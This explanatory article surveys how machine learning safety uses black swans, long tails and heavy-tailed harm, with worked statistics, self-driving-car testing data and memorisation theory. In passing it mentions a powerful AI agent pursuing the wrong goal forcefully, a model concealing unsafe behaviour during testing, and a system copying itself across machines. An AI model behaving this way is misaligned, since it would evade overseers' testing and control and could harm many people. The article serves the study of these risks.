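# Black swans, heavy tails and unknown unknowns in machine learning safety

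## How machine learning safety took up black swans and tail risk

Machine learning safety studies how to keep systems that learn from data, such as chatbots and self-driving cars, from doing harm. Around 2021, some researchers in the field began to describe the danger using terms from statistics and finance, such as "black swan", "long tail" and "tail risk". They argued that a few rare and extreme events account for most of the expected harm from AI systems, so a system's average test score is a poor guide to its safety.

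### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose a company's AI system handles a million customer requests a year and gets a thousand of them wrong. Of those mistakes, 999 cost $100 each to fix. The other deletes a client's records and costs $10 million. The possible costs, and how often each occurs, make up a distribution.

The mean of this distribution is the total cost divided by the number of failures, about $10,100, although no single failure cost close to that. A quantile is the value that a given share of the cases do not exceed. The median, which is the 50% quantile, is $100, and so is the 99.9% quantile. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where the large and infrequent values lie, and here it contains only one failure.

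Two more quantities turn this into a measure of risk. The failure rate is the share of uses in which the system fails, whatever each failure costs, and severity is the size of the harm done by one failure. Multiplying the failure rate by the average severity gives the expected harm per use:

expected harm = failure rate × average severity = 0.001 × $10,100 ≈ $10.10

Without the deleted records the failure rate would hardly change (it would be 0.0999%), but the expected harm would drop to about ten cents.

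Harm is heavy-tailed when the probability of very large losses falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning any curve that shrinks by a fixed proportion with each additional dollar of loss. A long tail of inputs, by contrast, is a distribution over kinds of situation in which very many kinds are each rare but together common. For example, a driver rarely meets a loose horse or a sofa in the fast lane, but meets something unusual fairly often.

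### From finance to machine learning

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, popularized the term "black swan" with a book of that name that has sold more than three million copies. The *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) uses the term for events that lie outside normal expectations, have an extreme impact and look explainable only in hindsight. Taleb claimed that a handful of these events account for nearly everything that matters in history and in individual lives, and that their influence has grown since the industrial revolution. Because the professionals who measure risk leave them out, he thought a portfolio manager's usual measure was no better than astrology as a guide to total risk. He argued that since nobody can predict black swans, people should prepare for their existence instead of trying to forecast them.

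This complaint applies easily to machine learning, where researchers have mostly judged a system by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) applied it explicitly to the field. Its four authors, from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, drew up an agenda of twelve research problems and put "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness" first. Robustness here means the ability to withstand adversaries, unusual situations and extreme events.

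"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" opens its discussion of black swans with the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. It then gives a more ordinary example, a stop sign that may stand at an angle, be partly hidden or appear on an LED panel. Sometimes a car should ignore a stop sign, as when a traffic officer holds one upside down or a pedestrian wears one on a shirt. These cases are unusual, but a mistake in any of them can kill someone. Models of the time were still unreliable in such cases, even with petabytes of driving data.

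Hendrycks and colleagues argued that matching human robustness would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had shown how badly even groups of people cope with rare events of great impact. They also expected future systems to work in larger and more connected environments, with more feedback loops and hence more extreme events. In their view, developers had some incentive to make systems partly robust but little to prepare for events outside past experience. They concluded that systems must be "*unusually* robust" where rare events dominate, and proposed harsher benchmarks, simulated shocks and models that adapt after deployment.

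The authors' references show that they borrowed from other fields. They cited Taleb's 2020 technical book on fat tails for the extreme impact of long-tail events, and a 1998 Building Seismic Safety Council publication on strengthening buildings against earthquakes for the statement that Black Swan events are inevitable. Although black swans and tail risks came first on the agenda, the authors gave them the middle of three grades for importance in an appendix, below five other problems.

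The authors also had in mind greater harm than their examples suggest. Hendrycks later explained in a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, that they had written for machine learning researchers at large. To avoid putting these readers off, they had "kept x-risks implicit" or referred to "permanent catastrophe". An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks also co-wrote a follow-up post explaining that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

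The newsletter comment also explained how tail events could lead to existential risk. An AI agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, might become unreliable during a novel or extreme event and start to pursue the wrong goal forcefully. If the agent were powerful enough, that accident could threaten everyone. Hendrycks pointed out that reliability was still far off even in a toy problem. Programs could read the typical handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images, but none could read atypical ones reliably.

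A year after the agenda, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, on existential risk from AI. They defined a tail risk as a low-probability risk that can carry large consequences. Citing Taleb and using COVID-19 as an example, they argued that scientists would be remiss to leave such risks from AI unexamined. They granted that many people think an existential catastrophe from AI is improbable, and cited some estimates that put the chance in single-digit percentages over the next century, but they still thought the work worth doing.

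Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that no real system can be totally reliable. The obstacles they named were adversaries, long tails, emergence (new behaviour that appears as a system grows) and unknown unknowns (possibilities that the people assessing a risk have not listed). Many risks become acceptable once a system is reliable enough, but they recognised no such point for existential risks, because one failure would be permanent. The table of research problems no longer listed black swans separately, although they still counted withstanding black swans as part of robustness.

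The fullest statement came in Hendrycks's 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which has a section on tail events, meaning rare events with a considerable impact. They need not be harmful, and the examples include the internet and ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in two months. In one illustration, a collection of minor events has a median impact of 3 and a mean of 4. Adding a single event with an impact of 10,000 leaves the median unchanged but raises the mean to 14. Hendrycks calculates the risk from a hazard as its probability times its severity, so a rare but severe hazard can pose as much risk as frequent small mishaps, or more.

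Not every quantity behaves like this. The tallest tenth of a group of people account for little more than a tenth of the group's total height, whereas the top 1% of musicians earn around 77% of all artists' revenue. A review question for *Tail Events and Black Swans*, on the AI Safety Book website, applies this contrast to harm. A shark usually cannot attack many people at once, so the worst attacks add little to the total harm. A forest fire spreads from tree to tree, so the few largest fires may do most of the damage.

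Hendrycks named two tail risks from AI. Someone could use a system to develop a bioweapon, or a system could break into a bank and wipe its financial records. One such event could determine whether deploying the system had been a good idea. The textbook describes black swans as tail events that most people could not have predicted. A major earthquake in California is not a black swan, because everybody knows that one is likely. Because nobody can know what form a tail event will take, Hendrycks advised organisations to "plan to plan", which means working out beforehand who will meet and how they will decide, and leaving the details of the response until the event.

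Other writers on AI safety were also using the phrase "black swan" by then. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might justify the claim that an AI system is safe, treats black swans as a fundamental barrier to showing that every system in a large population will always behave safely. *Position* (2025) argues that black swan events are inevitable in complex AI systems.

### The argument in steps

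The authors do not set their reasoning out as numbered premises, and they stress different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Deployed systems meet many situations that are each rare.
2. The harm from their failures is heavy-tailed.
3. So rare extreme events make up most of the expected harm.
4. So average-case testing misleads, and systems must be unusually robust.

The stop sign example supports premise 1, which is about what a system encounters. Taleb's work and cases such as the Flash Crash support premise 2, which is about how much harm a failure does. Hendrycks and colleagues used "long tail" for both the encounters and the harm, and their appendix defines the hazard as "unusual or extreme events" from a long-tail distribution.

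Step 3 uses the textbook's multiplication of probability by severity. Hendrycks's wording there is more careful than step 3 as stated above. Tail risks may equal or exceed everyday ones "depending on the exact values", and according to the website's summary, extreme events *can* dominate the expected impact. The full argument holds only if they actually do, for AI systems in particular.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, uses a story about fire insurance to show how step 4 should follow. In the story, people fix the causes of fires as they discover them. After a few decades, 95% of the fires are gone, and the insurance company's yearly claims of $5 million and once-a-decade claims of $25 million have almost disappeared. But its expected profit is as bad as ever, because the problem was always the ruinous fires, which have different causes that nobody has fixed. The company has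 also lost the smaller fires that served as warnings. By this reasoning, a developer who fixes whatever ordinary testing finds will see the failure rate fall every year while most of the expected harm remains.

Hendrycks and colleagues add to these four steps the claim that some of the events cannot be foreseen. They listed unknown unknowns among the hazards that work on black swans should reduce. They also observed that foresight varies from person to person, since a few people saw the stock market crash of 1987 as a possibility while almost everybody else had no idea of it. Better testing is not enough to deal with unforeseen events. Testers can simulate a rare event they know of, as carmakers simulate strange road scenes, but they cannot deliberately write a test for an event that none of them has thought of.

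In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) contrasted mainstream AI research, which optimises average performance, with safety research, which has to bound the worst outcomes under "fat-tailed" risk. Where losses have a long tail, Navaie wrote, "mean performance is not a summary of the object of interest". Most of the field would call a 99.9% success rate excellent, but the other 0.1% could include an existential catastrophe. Navaie added that an advanced model may conceal unsafe behaviour during testing, so even a pass is open to doubt, a difficulty that nuclear engineers largely do not face.

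By Navaie's count, safety researchers do not consistently follow this advice. In a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment (keeping AI systems' objectives and behaviour compatible with human values), four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from about 17% to 69%.

Navaie also looked to commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but declined to set a comparable number for AI. Alignment research has no actuarial record to draw base rates from, its failure modes are not well defined, and the systems keep changing.

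## The long tail of inputs and how much testing leaves unseen

Premise 1 of the argument, that deployed systems meet many situations that are each rare, covers only how often situations occur, not how severe a mistake in any of them would be. The list of odd stop signs that Hendrycks and colleagues began also includes signs on open gates and on the raised arms of toll booths, and nobody could ever finish it.

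Sometimes every part of a scene is ordinary and only the combination is rare. Philip Koopman (2026) gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, drawing on about 30 years of work on self-driving cars. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

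### A worked example

Suppose a system meets 10,000 kinds of situation, and the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/k. The second kind is then half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Statisticians call this a Zipf distribution, and many image and text datasets look roughly like it. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so each 1/k must be divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, which is about 9.79:

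p_k = 1 / (9.79 × k)

The most common kind makes up about 10% of inputs, and the top 100 kinds make up 53%. The other 9,900 kinds make up 47%, and each accounts for at most about one input in a thousand.

Now let testers draw n inputs at random. One test misses kind k with probability 1 − p_k, so all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p_k)^n. For the 1,000th most common kind, which turns up once in about 9,800 inputs, 1,000 tests will miss it 90% of the time. The unseen share, which statisticians call the missing mass, is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. To get its expected value, multiply each kind's probability by the chance that the tests missed it, and add up the results:

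expected unseen share = sum over all k of p_k × (1 − p_k)^n

| Random tests | Kinds never tested | Share of deployed inputs belonging to those kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 9,500 | 41% |
| 10,000 | about 7,200 | 18% |
| 100,000 | about 1,400 | 2% |

The unseen share in the last row is low only because the list stops at 10,000 kinds. With a billion kinds in the same 1/k pattern, 100,000 tests would leave about 55% of deployed inputs unseen.

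The unseen share measures how much of a system's future work the testers have no direct evidence about. It is not a failure rate, because the system may handle untested kinds of situations well.

### Estimating the unseen share

Real testers do not know the probabilities, or even how many kinds there are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate needs only the test results:

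estimated unseen share = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

In the worked example, 10,000 tests would turn up about 1,840 kinds exactly once. Dividing by 10,000 gives 18%, which matches the table.

A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n tests with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), which is exactly the expected unseen share after n − 1 tests. One more test hardly changes this share, which is why the estimate works.

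The estimate assumes independent samples from a single unknown distribution, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) sets out, so it excludes possibilities outside that distribution. Test drives in Phoenix can show how much of driving in Phoenix the testers have yet to see, but not how much of driving in a Boston winter.

The estimate also depends on how testers decide which inputs count as the same kind. If they count all stop signs as one kind, fewer kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will be lower than if they sort the signs by angle, lighting and who is holding them.

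Even a good estimate gives only the combined probability of the unseen kinds. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most results in this area do not extend to the probability of any particular missing event. The estimate can also be poor in relative terms. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that, for some distributions, the ratio of the estimate to the true value does not converge to 1 as the sample grows. The ratio does converge to 1 when the probabilities of the rare kinds fall off roughly as a power law.

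### No failures in n tests

Testers often have a simpler result to interpret, which is that nothing went wrong. If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so a thousand clean tests only rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of runs of n tests would include at least one failure.

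The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

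That was the minimum, because it assumed perfect performance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to demonstrate an injury rate that low. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

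### The miles driven since

Waymo, now Alphabet's robotaxi company, released its cars and has accumulated the miles in service. According to Waymo's safety data, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, which is almost exactly RAND's minimum.

The data are strong evidence about injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure implies only about 3 such crashes, where the human benchmark predicts about 58. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 reaches only about 9, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap.

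*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than recent car models with modern driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re led that line of research with Waymo.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely pass the test. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and does not report them separately.

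Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder than the formula suggests. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane, according to the police account reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault in its comparisons, but someone asking whether the software drives safely might leave this one out. With so few deaths, one such decision could change the answer.

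The rule of three also assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same conditions. Waymo pools miles from many software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each release. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the five areas gets appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reported a similar objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record therefore supports a claim about these cities but provides little evidence of how the cars would perform on a snowy mountain road.

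Even within the five areas, results for particular kinds of crash differed from the average. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against a benchmark of 169.

### Whether fixing what turns up is enough

Developers fix the surprises they find in testing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) gave an example of how little this may achieve. In his example, two self-driving cars each run into an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix every surprise that comes up.

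By then, the car with 100 kinds of surprise has met each about ten times, so with luck the engineers have fixed them all. The car with 100,000 kinds has met only 1% of them. After all the repairs, it runs into a surprise every 1.01 million miles, almost as often as before.

In the terms used here, this example is a long tail of inputs, though Koopman called it a heavy tail. It is about how many rare kinds of surprise there are, and every one of them could be equally harmful.

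Before the repairs, each car has had about 1,000 surprises, but the Good–Turing estimate differs between them. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost no surprise is the only one of its kind, so the estimated share of surprises that belong to unseen kinds is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. A developer who keeps a careful log can therefore find out whether repairs are likely to prevent many future surprises.

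Iterative improvement can sometimes remove most of the problem, so the forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes too far in holding that it cannot handle long tails at all. If 10,000 kinds of surprise follow the 1/k pattern, fixing every kind found among the first 10,000 surprises removes 82% of the problem. Reaching 98% takes ten times as much testing, though, and until then a product that is useful only when it almost never fails may not be worth much.

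Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short post on the same argument, concludes more narrowly that a heavy tail of surprises *could* make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing inadequate. Cars would then also need to detect when they had met something new, and stay safe while uncertain.

By 2026 Koopman was more pessimistic. Companies had spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there were too many edge cases to catch them all. It was still unclear whether they could catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. Koopman thought that would take at least a decade, if it could be done at all.

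Koopman also pointed out that a fix may not work, whereas the 2018 example had assumed that it would. Waymo's cars, for example, had been passing school buses with flashing red lights, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said that it had finished updating the software by mid-November 2025. A year later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had come after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School buses are a common sight, so this is better evidence that fixes can fail than that the world has too many surprises.

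Waymo argues that its cars can handle rare situations. They drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet situations that one person might meet once in a lifetime, and Waymo says their crash rates would not be so low if they could not cope. This is a fair argument about situations that are rare for one driver but common for a fleet, but it does not cover situations that are rare even for the fleet.

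The cars can also contact a human assistant in uncommon situations, and Waymo says this is one reason it has been able to expand safely. Koopman sees these assistants as the industry's unspoken admission that software alone cannot handle the tail. The arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help, but machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for.

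### Learning from a single example

Rare situations are a problem for training as well as testing, since a model may see only one example of a kind, or none. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used this to explain why image and text classifiers often got 95–100% of their training examples right but only 50–80% of new ones, which had puzzled researchers. The classifiers had evidently memorised many training examples, including mislabelled ones, and textbook theory treated such memorisation as a fault.

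Feldman counted a label as memorised if the model gets it right after training on the full dataset but probably would not if that one example were removed. In symbols,

memorisation = P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it)

and a value above some threshold, such as 0.5, counts as memorised.

Suppose that a training set of n examples contains one photograph of an unusual bird. If birds like it make up about 1/n of all inputs, the model will probably encounter more of them, and memorising the label will help. If they are far rarer, memorising it is useless but does little harm. One photograph is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, so the best policy is to memorise the label in either case.

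In Feldman's calculation for a 1/k distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of new inputs belong to kinds the model has never seen. If the model can only guess among ten equally common labels on these inputs, it gets nine-tenths of them wrong, so even the best possible algorithm has an error rate of about 15%. An algorithm that fails to fit the one-off examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

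The theory also fits what happens when developers limit memorisation to protect privacy. On one set of digit images, a model trained under such limits reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% without them. Feldman expected such losses to fall disproportionately on less common groups in the data.

Later work has mostly built on this account, with some reservations. The review *SoK* (2023) says that models are likely to memorise tail examples, including those that don't help with new inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports further proofs that accurate learning requires memorising one-off examples, but says it is unclear how far these results apply to typical datasets.

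Feldman's calculation assumes that a model can only guess on kinds of input it has not seen. That may be too pessimistic when only the combination of features is new. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine their features in new ways. If so, a self-driving car that has learned about hand-held signs and about school crossings might cope with the two together the first time it encounters them.

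## Heavy-tailed harm, where a few events make up most of the damage

A long tail of inputs doesn't determine how much harm each failure does. Premise 2 of the argument is that this harm is heavy-tailed. Several quite different distributions are heavy-tailed, and only some of them support step 3, that rare extreme events make up most of the expected harm.

### Thin, heavy and power-law tails

Tails differ in how quickly the survival function, P(X > x), falls as x grows. A tail is thin if it falls at least as fast as some exponential. The simplest example is the exponential distribution itself:

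P(X > x) = e^(−x/mean)

In an exponential distribution, the probability of exceeding x drops by a factor of about 2.7 each time x increases by the mean. The bell curve, which roughly describes human height, has an even thinner tail.

Heavy tails, which fall more slowly than any exponential, include the log-normal. Harm is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve with some mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread). If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, then

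P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

A power-law tail is a heavy tail that eventually falls more slowly still. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, no event is smaller than some minimum L, and above that

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. The table compares examples of all three with the same mean.

| Harm greater than | Exponential | Log-normal (σ = 1.5) | Pareto (α = 1.5) |
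|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the mean | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 160 |
| 100 times the mean | 1 in 3 × 10^43 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 1,000 times the mean | practically never | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 160,000 |

The log-normal is actually the worst of the three at ten times the mean, and the Pareto overtakes it only further out.

The tail index α also determines which averages are finite. For a Pareto distribution, the average of X^p is αL^p/(α − p) if p is less than α, and infinite otherwise. The mean is the case p = 1, so it is finite only if α is above 1. The variance depends on the average of X², so it is finite only if α is above 2. Thin-tailed and log-normal distributions have finite averages for every power. When the mean is infinite, the average loss over a growing record tends to keep rising instead of settling down, even though each loss is finite.

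Writers use "heavy-tailed", "fat-tailed" and "long-tailed" inconsistently. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, explains that every fat-tailed (power-law) distribution is subexponential, every subexponential distribution is long-tailed, and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but the converses are false. "Long-tailed" here describes a property of the survival function and is unrelated to the long tail of inputs.

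### One big event or many moderate ones

The subexponential class covers nearly all the heavy tails that people use in practice, including the log-normal and the power law. Its definition concerns two independent losses from the same distribution. For very large x,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) ≈ 2 × P(X > x)

The right-hand side is roughly the probability that at least one loss exceeds x by itself. So when the total is enormous, one loss almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Probabilists call this *the principle of a single big jump*, which is also the title of a paper on it.

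Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates the principle with two people chosen at random. If their combined height is 4.1 metres, both are most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If their combined wealth is $36 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

Under a bell curve, two losses in a row that each exceed the mean by three standard deviations are about 1,800 times as likely as one loss that exceeds it by six. But under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, one loss above 200 is about 350 times as likely as two in a row above 100.

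Insurers rely on large totals building up from many separate claims, so Taleb advises never writing an uncapped insurance contract where a catastrophe is possible.

The principle can fail when losses depend on one another, a problem that *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines. For instance, if two losses are always equal, each makes up half of the total, however large it is.

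### How much the worst 1% of events contribute

The harm in a disastrous year comes mostly from one large event, but step 3 is about expected harm over all years. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, we can calculate exactly what share of that expected harm comes from the worst events.

Let q be the fraction of events that count as the worst, such as 0.01. These are the events above the threshold x_q where (L/x_q)^α = q, so

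x_q = L × q^(−1/α)

The average of all events is αL/(α − 1), and the average of those above the threshold is αx_q/(α − 1), which is q^(−1/α) times as large. Since the worst events are a fraction q of the total number,

share of the harm = q × q^(−1/α) = q^(1 − 1/α)

| Distribution of harm | Share from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% | 81% |
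| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 32% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 5% | 22% |
| Exponential (thin tail) | 6% | 33% |

In a Pareto distribution with α = 3, the worst events contribute slightly less of the total harm than they do in a thin-tailed exponential distribution. The smallest possible event in this Pareto distribution is two-thirds the size of the average, so ordinary events make up much of the total.

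Premise 2 is not enough to establish step 3, because harm can have a power-law tail and still come mostly from ordinary failures. In a Pareto distribution, the worst 1% of events cause at least half of the harm only if α is below about 1.18, and the worst 10% do only if α is below about 1.43.

### From shark attacks to epidemics

The textbook's contrast between shark attacks and forest fires is about prediction as well as this kind of concentration. According to the AI Safety Book website, we can probably estimate the number of victims of a shark attack to the right order of magnitude, but our best guess about the next forest fire could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

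As with the fires, a few epidemics account for most of the deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least about a thousand people. Its central estimates add up to about 351 million deaths. The Black Death accounts for 39% of these, and together with the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu it accounts for 74%. The 36 least deadly epidemics killed about 560,000 people in total, or 0.2% of all the deaths.

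The older figures are rough, and the list is incomplete. For example, it has only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, and it omits ten large Spanish epidemics that Corral found. But adding more epidemics of ordinary size would hardly change the total number of deaths, so the finding that a few epidemics caused most of the deaths is fairly secure.

The type of tail is much less certain. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail index of about 0.62, which would imply an infinite mean if deaths had no upper limit. Corral replied that a log-normal distribution fits the same data equally well.

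To see how much the choice of distribution matters, Corral considered an epidemic that had already killed a million people, as COVID-19 had by then. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached a million deaths killed 21 million people on average. The expected final toll was about 109 million under the fitted log-normal and infinite under a power law with α below 1. Corral offered these figures only as a mathematical exercise, but they show that rejecting the power law would not make the risk small.

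### What could make harm from AI heavy-tailed

Accidents that happen independently tend to average out. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) explains that a system's large-scale fluctuations follow a bell curve when its parts are independent, but that extreme fluctuations can become far more likely when the parts depend on one another. Writers on AI risk point to several ways this might happen.

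One source of heavy tails is harm that spreads through connected systems. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects R others on average. Corral explains that the size of outbreaks has a thin tail if R is below 1 and a power-law tail with α = 1/2 if R is exactly 1. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or, in an unlimited population, never stops. So in this model, connections produce a power law only when R is exactly 1. The model is highly idealised, but Corral suggests that real epidemics may end up near R = 1 because people act to contain them as deaths mount.

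For AI, the equivalent of R would be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues, by analogy with other complex systems, that failures could cascade in this way as AI systems become part of critical infrastructure. For example, an AI system might control the water supply that cools the data centres that run other AI systems.

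Harm can also multiply over time. Suppose malware does one unit of damage at first, and the damage doubles every hour until defenders stop it. If they have a 50% chance of stopping it each hour, the damage reaches 2^k with probability (1/2)^k. The probability of reaching x is then 1/x, a power law with α = 1. If the chance is 75%, the probability is (1/4)^k, or 1/x², and α rises to 2. A faster response therefore reduces the typical damage and also makes the tail lighter.

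This reasoning applies to AI only where the harm compounds, as it might if a system copied itself onto other machines, but not when a chatbot gives one patient bad medical advice. Cirillo and Taleb make a similar distinction when they object to comparing deaths from infectious disease with deaths from falls from ladders.

Feedback is a related mechanism. In a financial market, falling prices can lead people and programs to sell, which pushes prices down further. Downey's chapter *The Long Tail of Disaster* examines the Dow Jones stock index since 1885. On about 95% of days it moved by less than 2%, but on 19 October 1987 it fell by 22.6%. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* reasons from markets to AI here too. The Flash Crash is closer to direct evidence because it involved automated trading systems, but a single event cannot establish the shape of the tail.

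Many copies of one model may also fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance per day of making an error that costs $1 million. The expected cost is $1 million a day. If the copies fail independently, more than ten errors will occur on the same day only about once in 100 million days. If they all fail on the same rare input, the expected cost is the same, but the company loses $1 billion on one day in a thousand and nothing on the other days.

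This damage is concentrated but not heavy-tailed, because no day can cost more than $1 billion. It would be heavy-tailed only if the number of copies affected varied enormously from one flaw to another.

Some evidence suggests that copies of an AI system share flaws. Waymo's cars run common software, and the school bus inquiry covers thousands of them. But the cars passed the buses on separate occasions, so this does not show that AI systems fail simultaneously. The possibility of simultaneous failure matters for *Safety Cases*, which proposes designing groups of AI systems so that many would have to misbehave before the result was unacceptable. *Safety Cases* compares these systems to independent brakes on each wheel of a car. The comparison is much weaker if the systems are identical copies that the same input can mislead.

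The last mechanism is a threshold. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, modelled an AI system with a fluctuating setting c, which might stand for its computing power or the strength of an attack on it. Below a critical value c₀ the system is safe. Above c₀ it jumps to a very different state, and in the main example the harm grows as a power of the overshoot:

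harm = (c − c₀)^k

The formula does not guarantee the Pareto-like tail that Perrier concluded the harm has. The harm exceeds y when c exceeds c₀ + y^(1/k), so the tail of the harm depends on the tail of c. If k = 1 and large overshoots are exponentially unlikely, the harm is thin-tailed. The formula gives a power law for harm only if we assume one for c.

Perrier's proof is also inconsistent. It first assumes that the overshoot needed for harm y shrinks to zero as y grows, but later uses an overshoot that grows with y. A power law with α = 1/k would follow if the harm were instead (c − c₀)^(−k), but then barely crossing the threshold would cause more harm than crossing it by a wide margin. The model uses no data from AI systems, so it only suggests how a threshold might matter.

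### If harm has a maximum

One objection is that every real harm has a limit. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. A reader of *What's Hard About Long Tails?* made the same point about the fire insurance company it describes. Even if every building the company covered burned down, it would lose only a finite amount, perhaps $10 billion.

The objection is mathematically correct, since any quantity with a finite maximum has a finite mean and variance, and it is a useful warning against extending a fitted curve too far. Downey fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the costs of 125 very expensive disasters, then imagined a world where human height had an equally thick tail. In that world, the tallest person in a million would be 59 metres tall, and the tallest in the United States would be 160,000 kilometres.

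But a finite mean can still be very large and depend almost entirely on the maximum. For example, a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 0.5, cut off at a cap H and rescaled so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1, has a mean of exactly the square root of H.

| Tail index | Mean with a cap of 10^6 | Mean with a cap of 10^9 | Mean with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 1,000 | 31,600 | infinite |
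| α = 1.1 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 11 |
| α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

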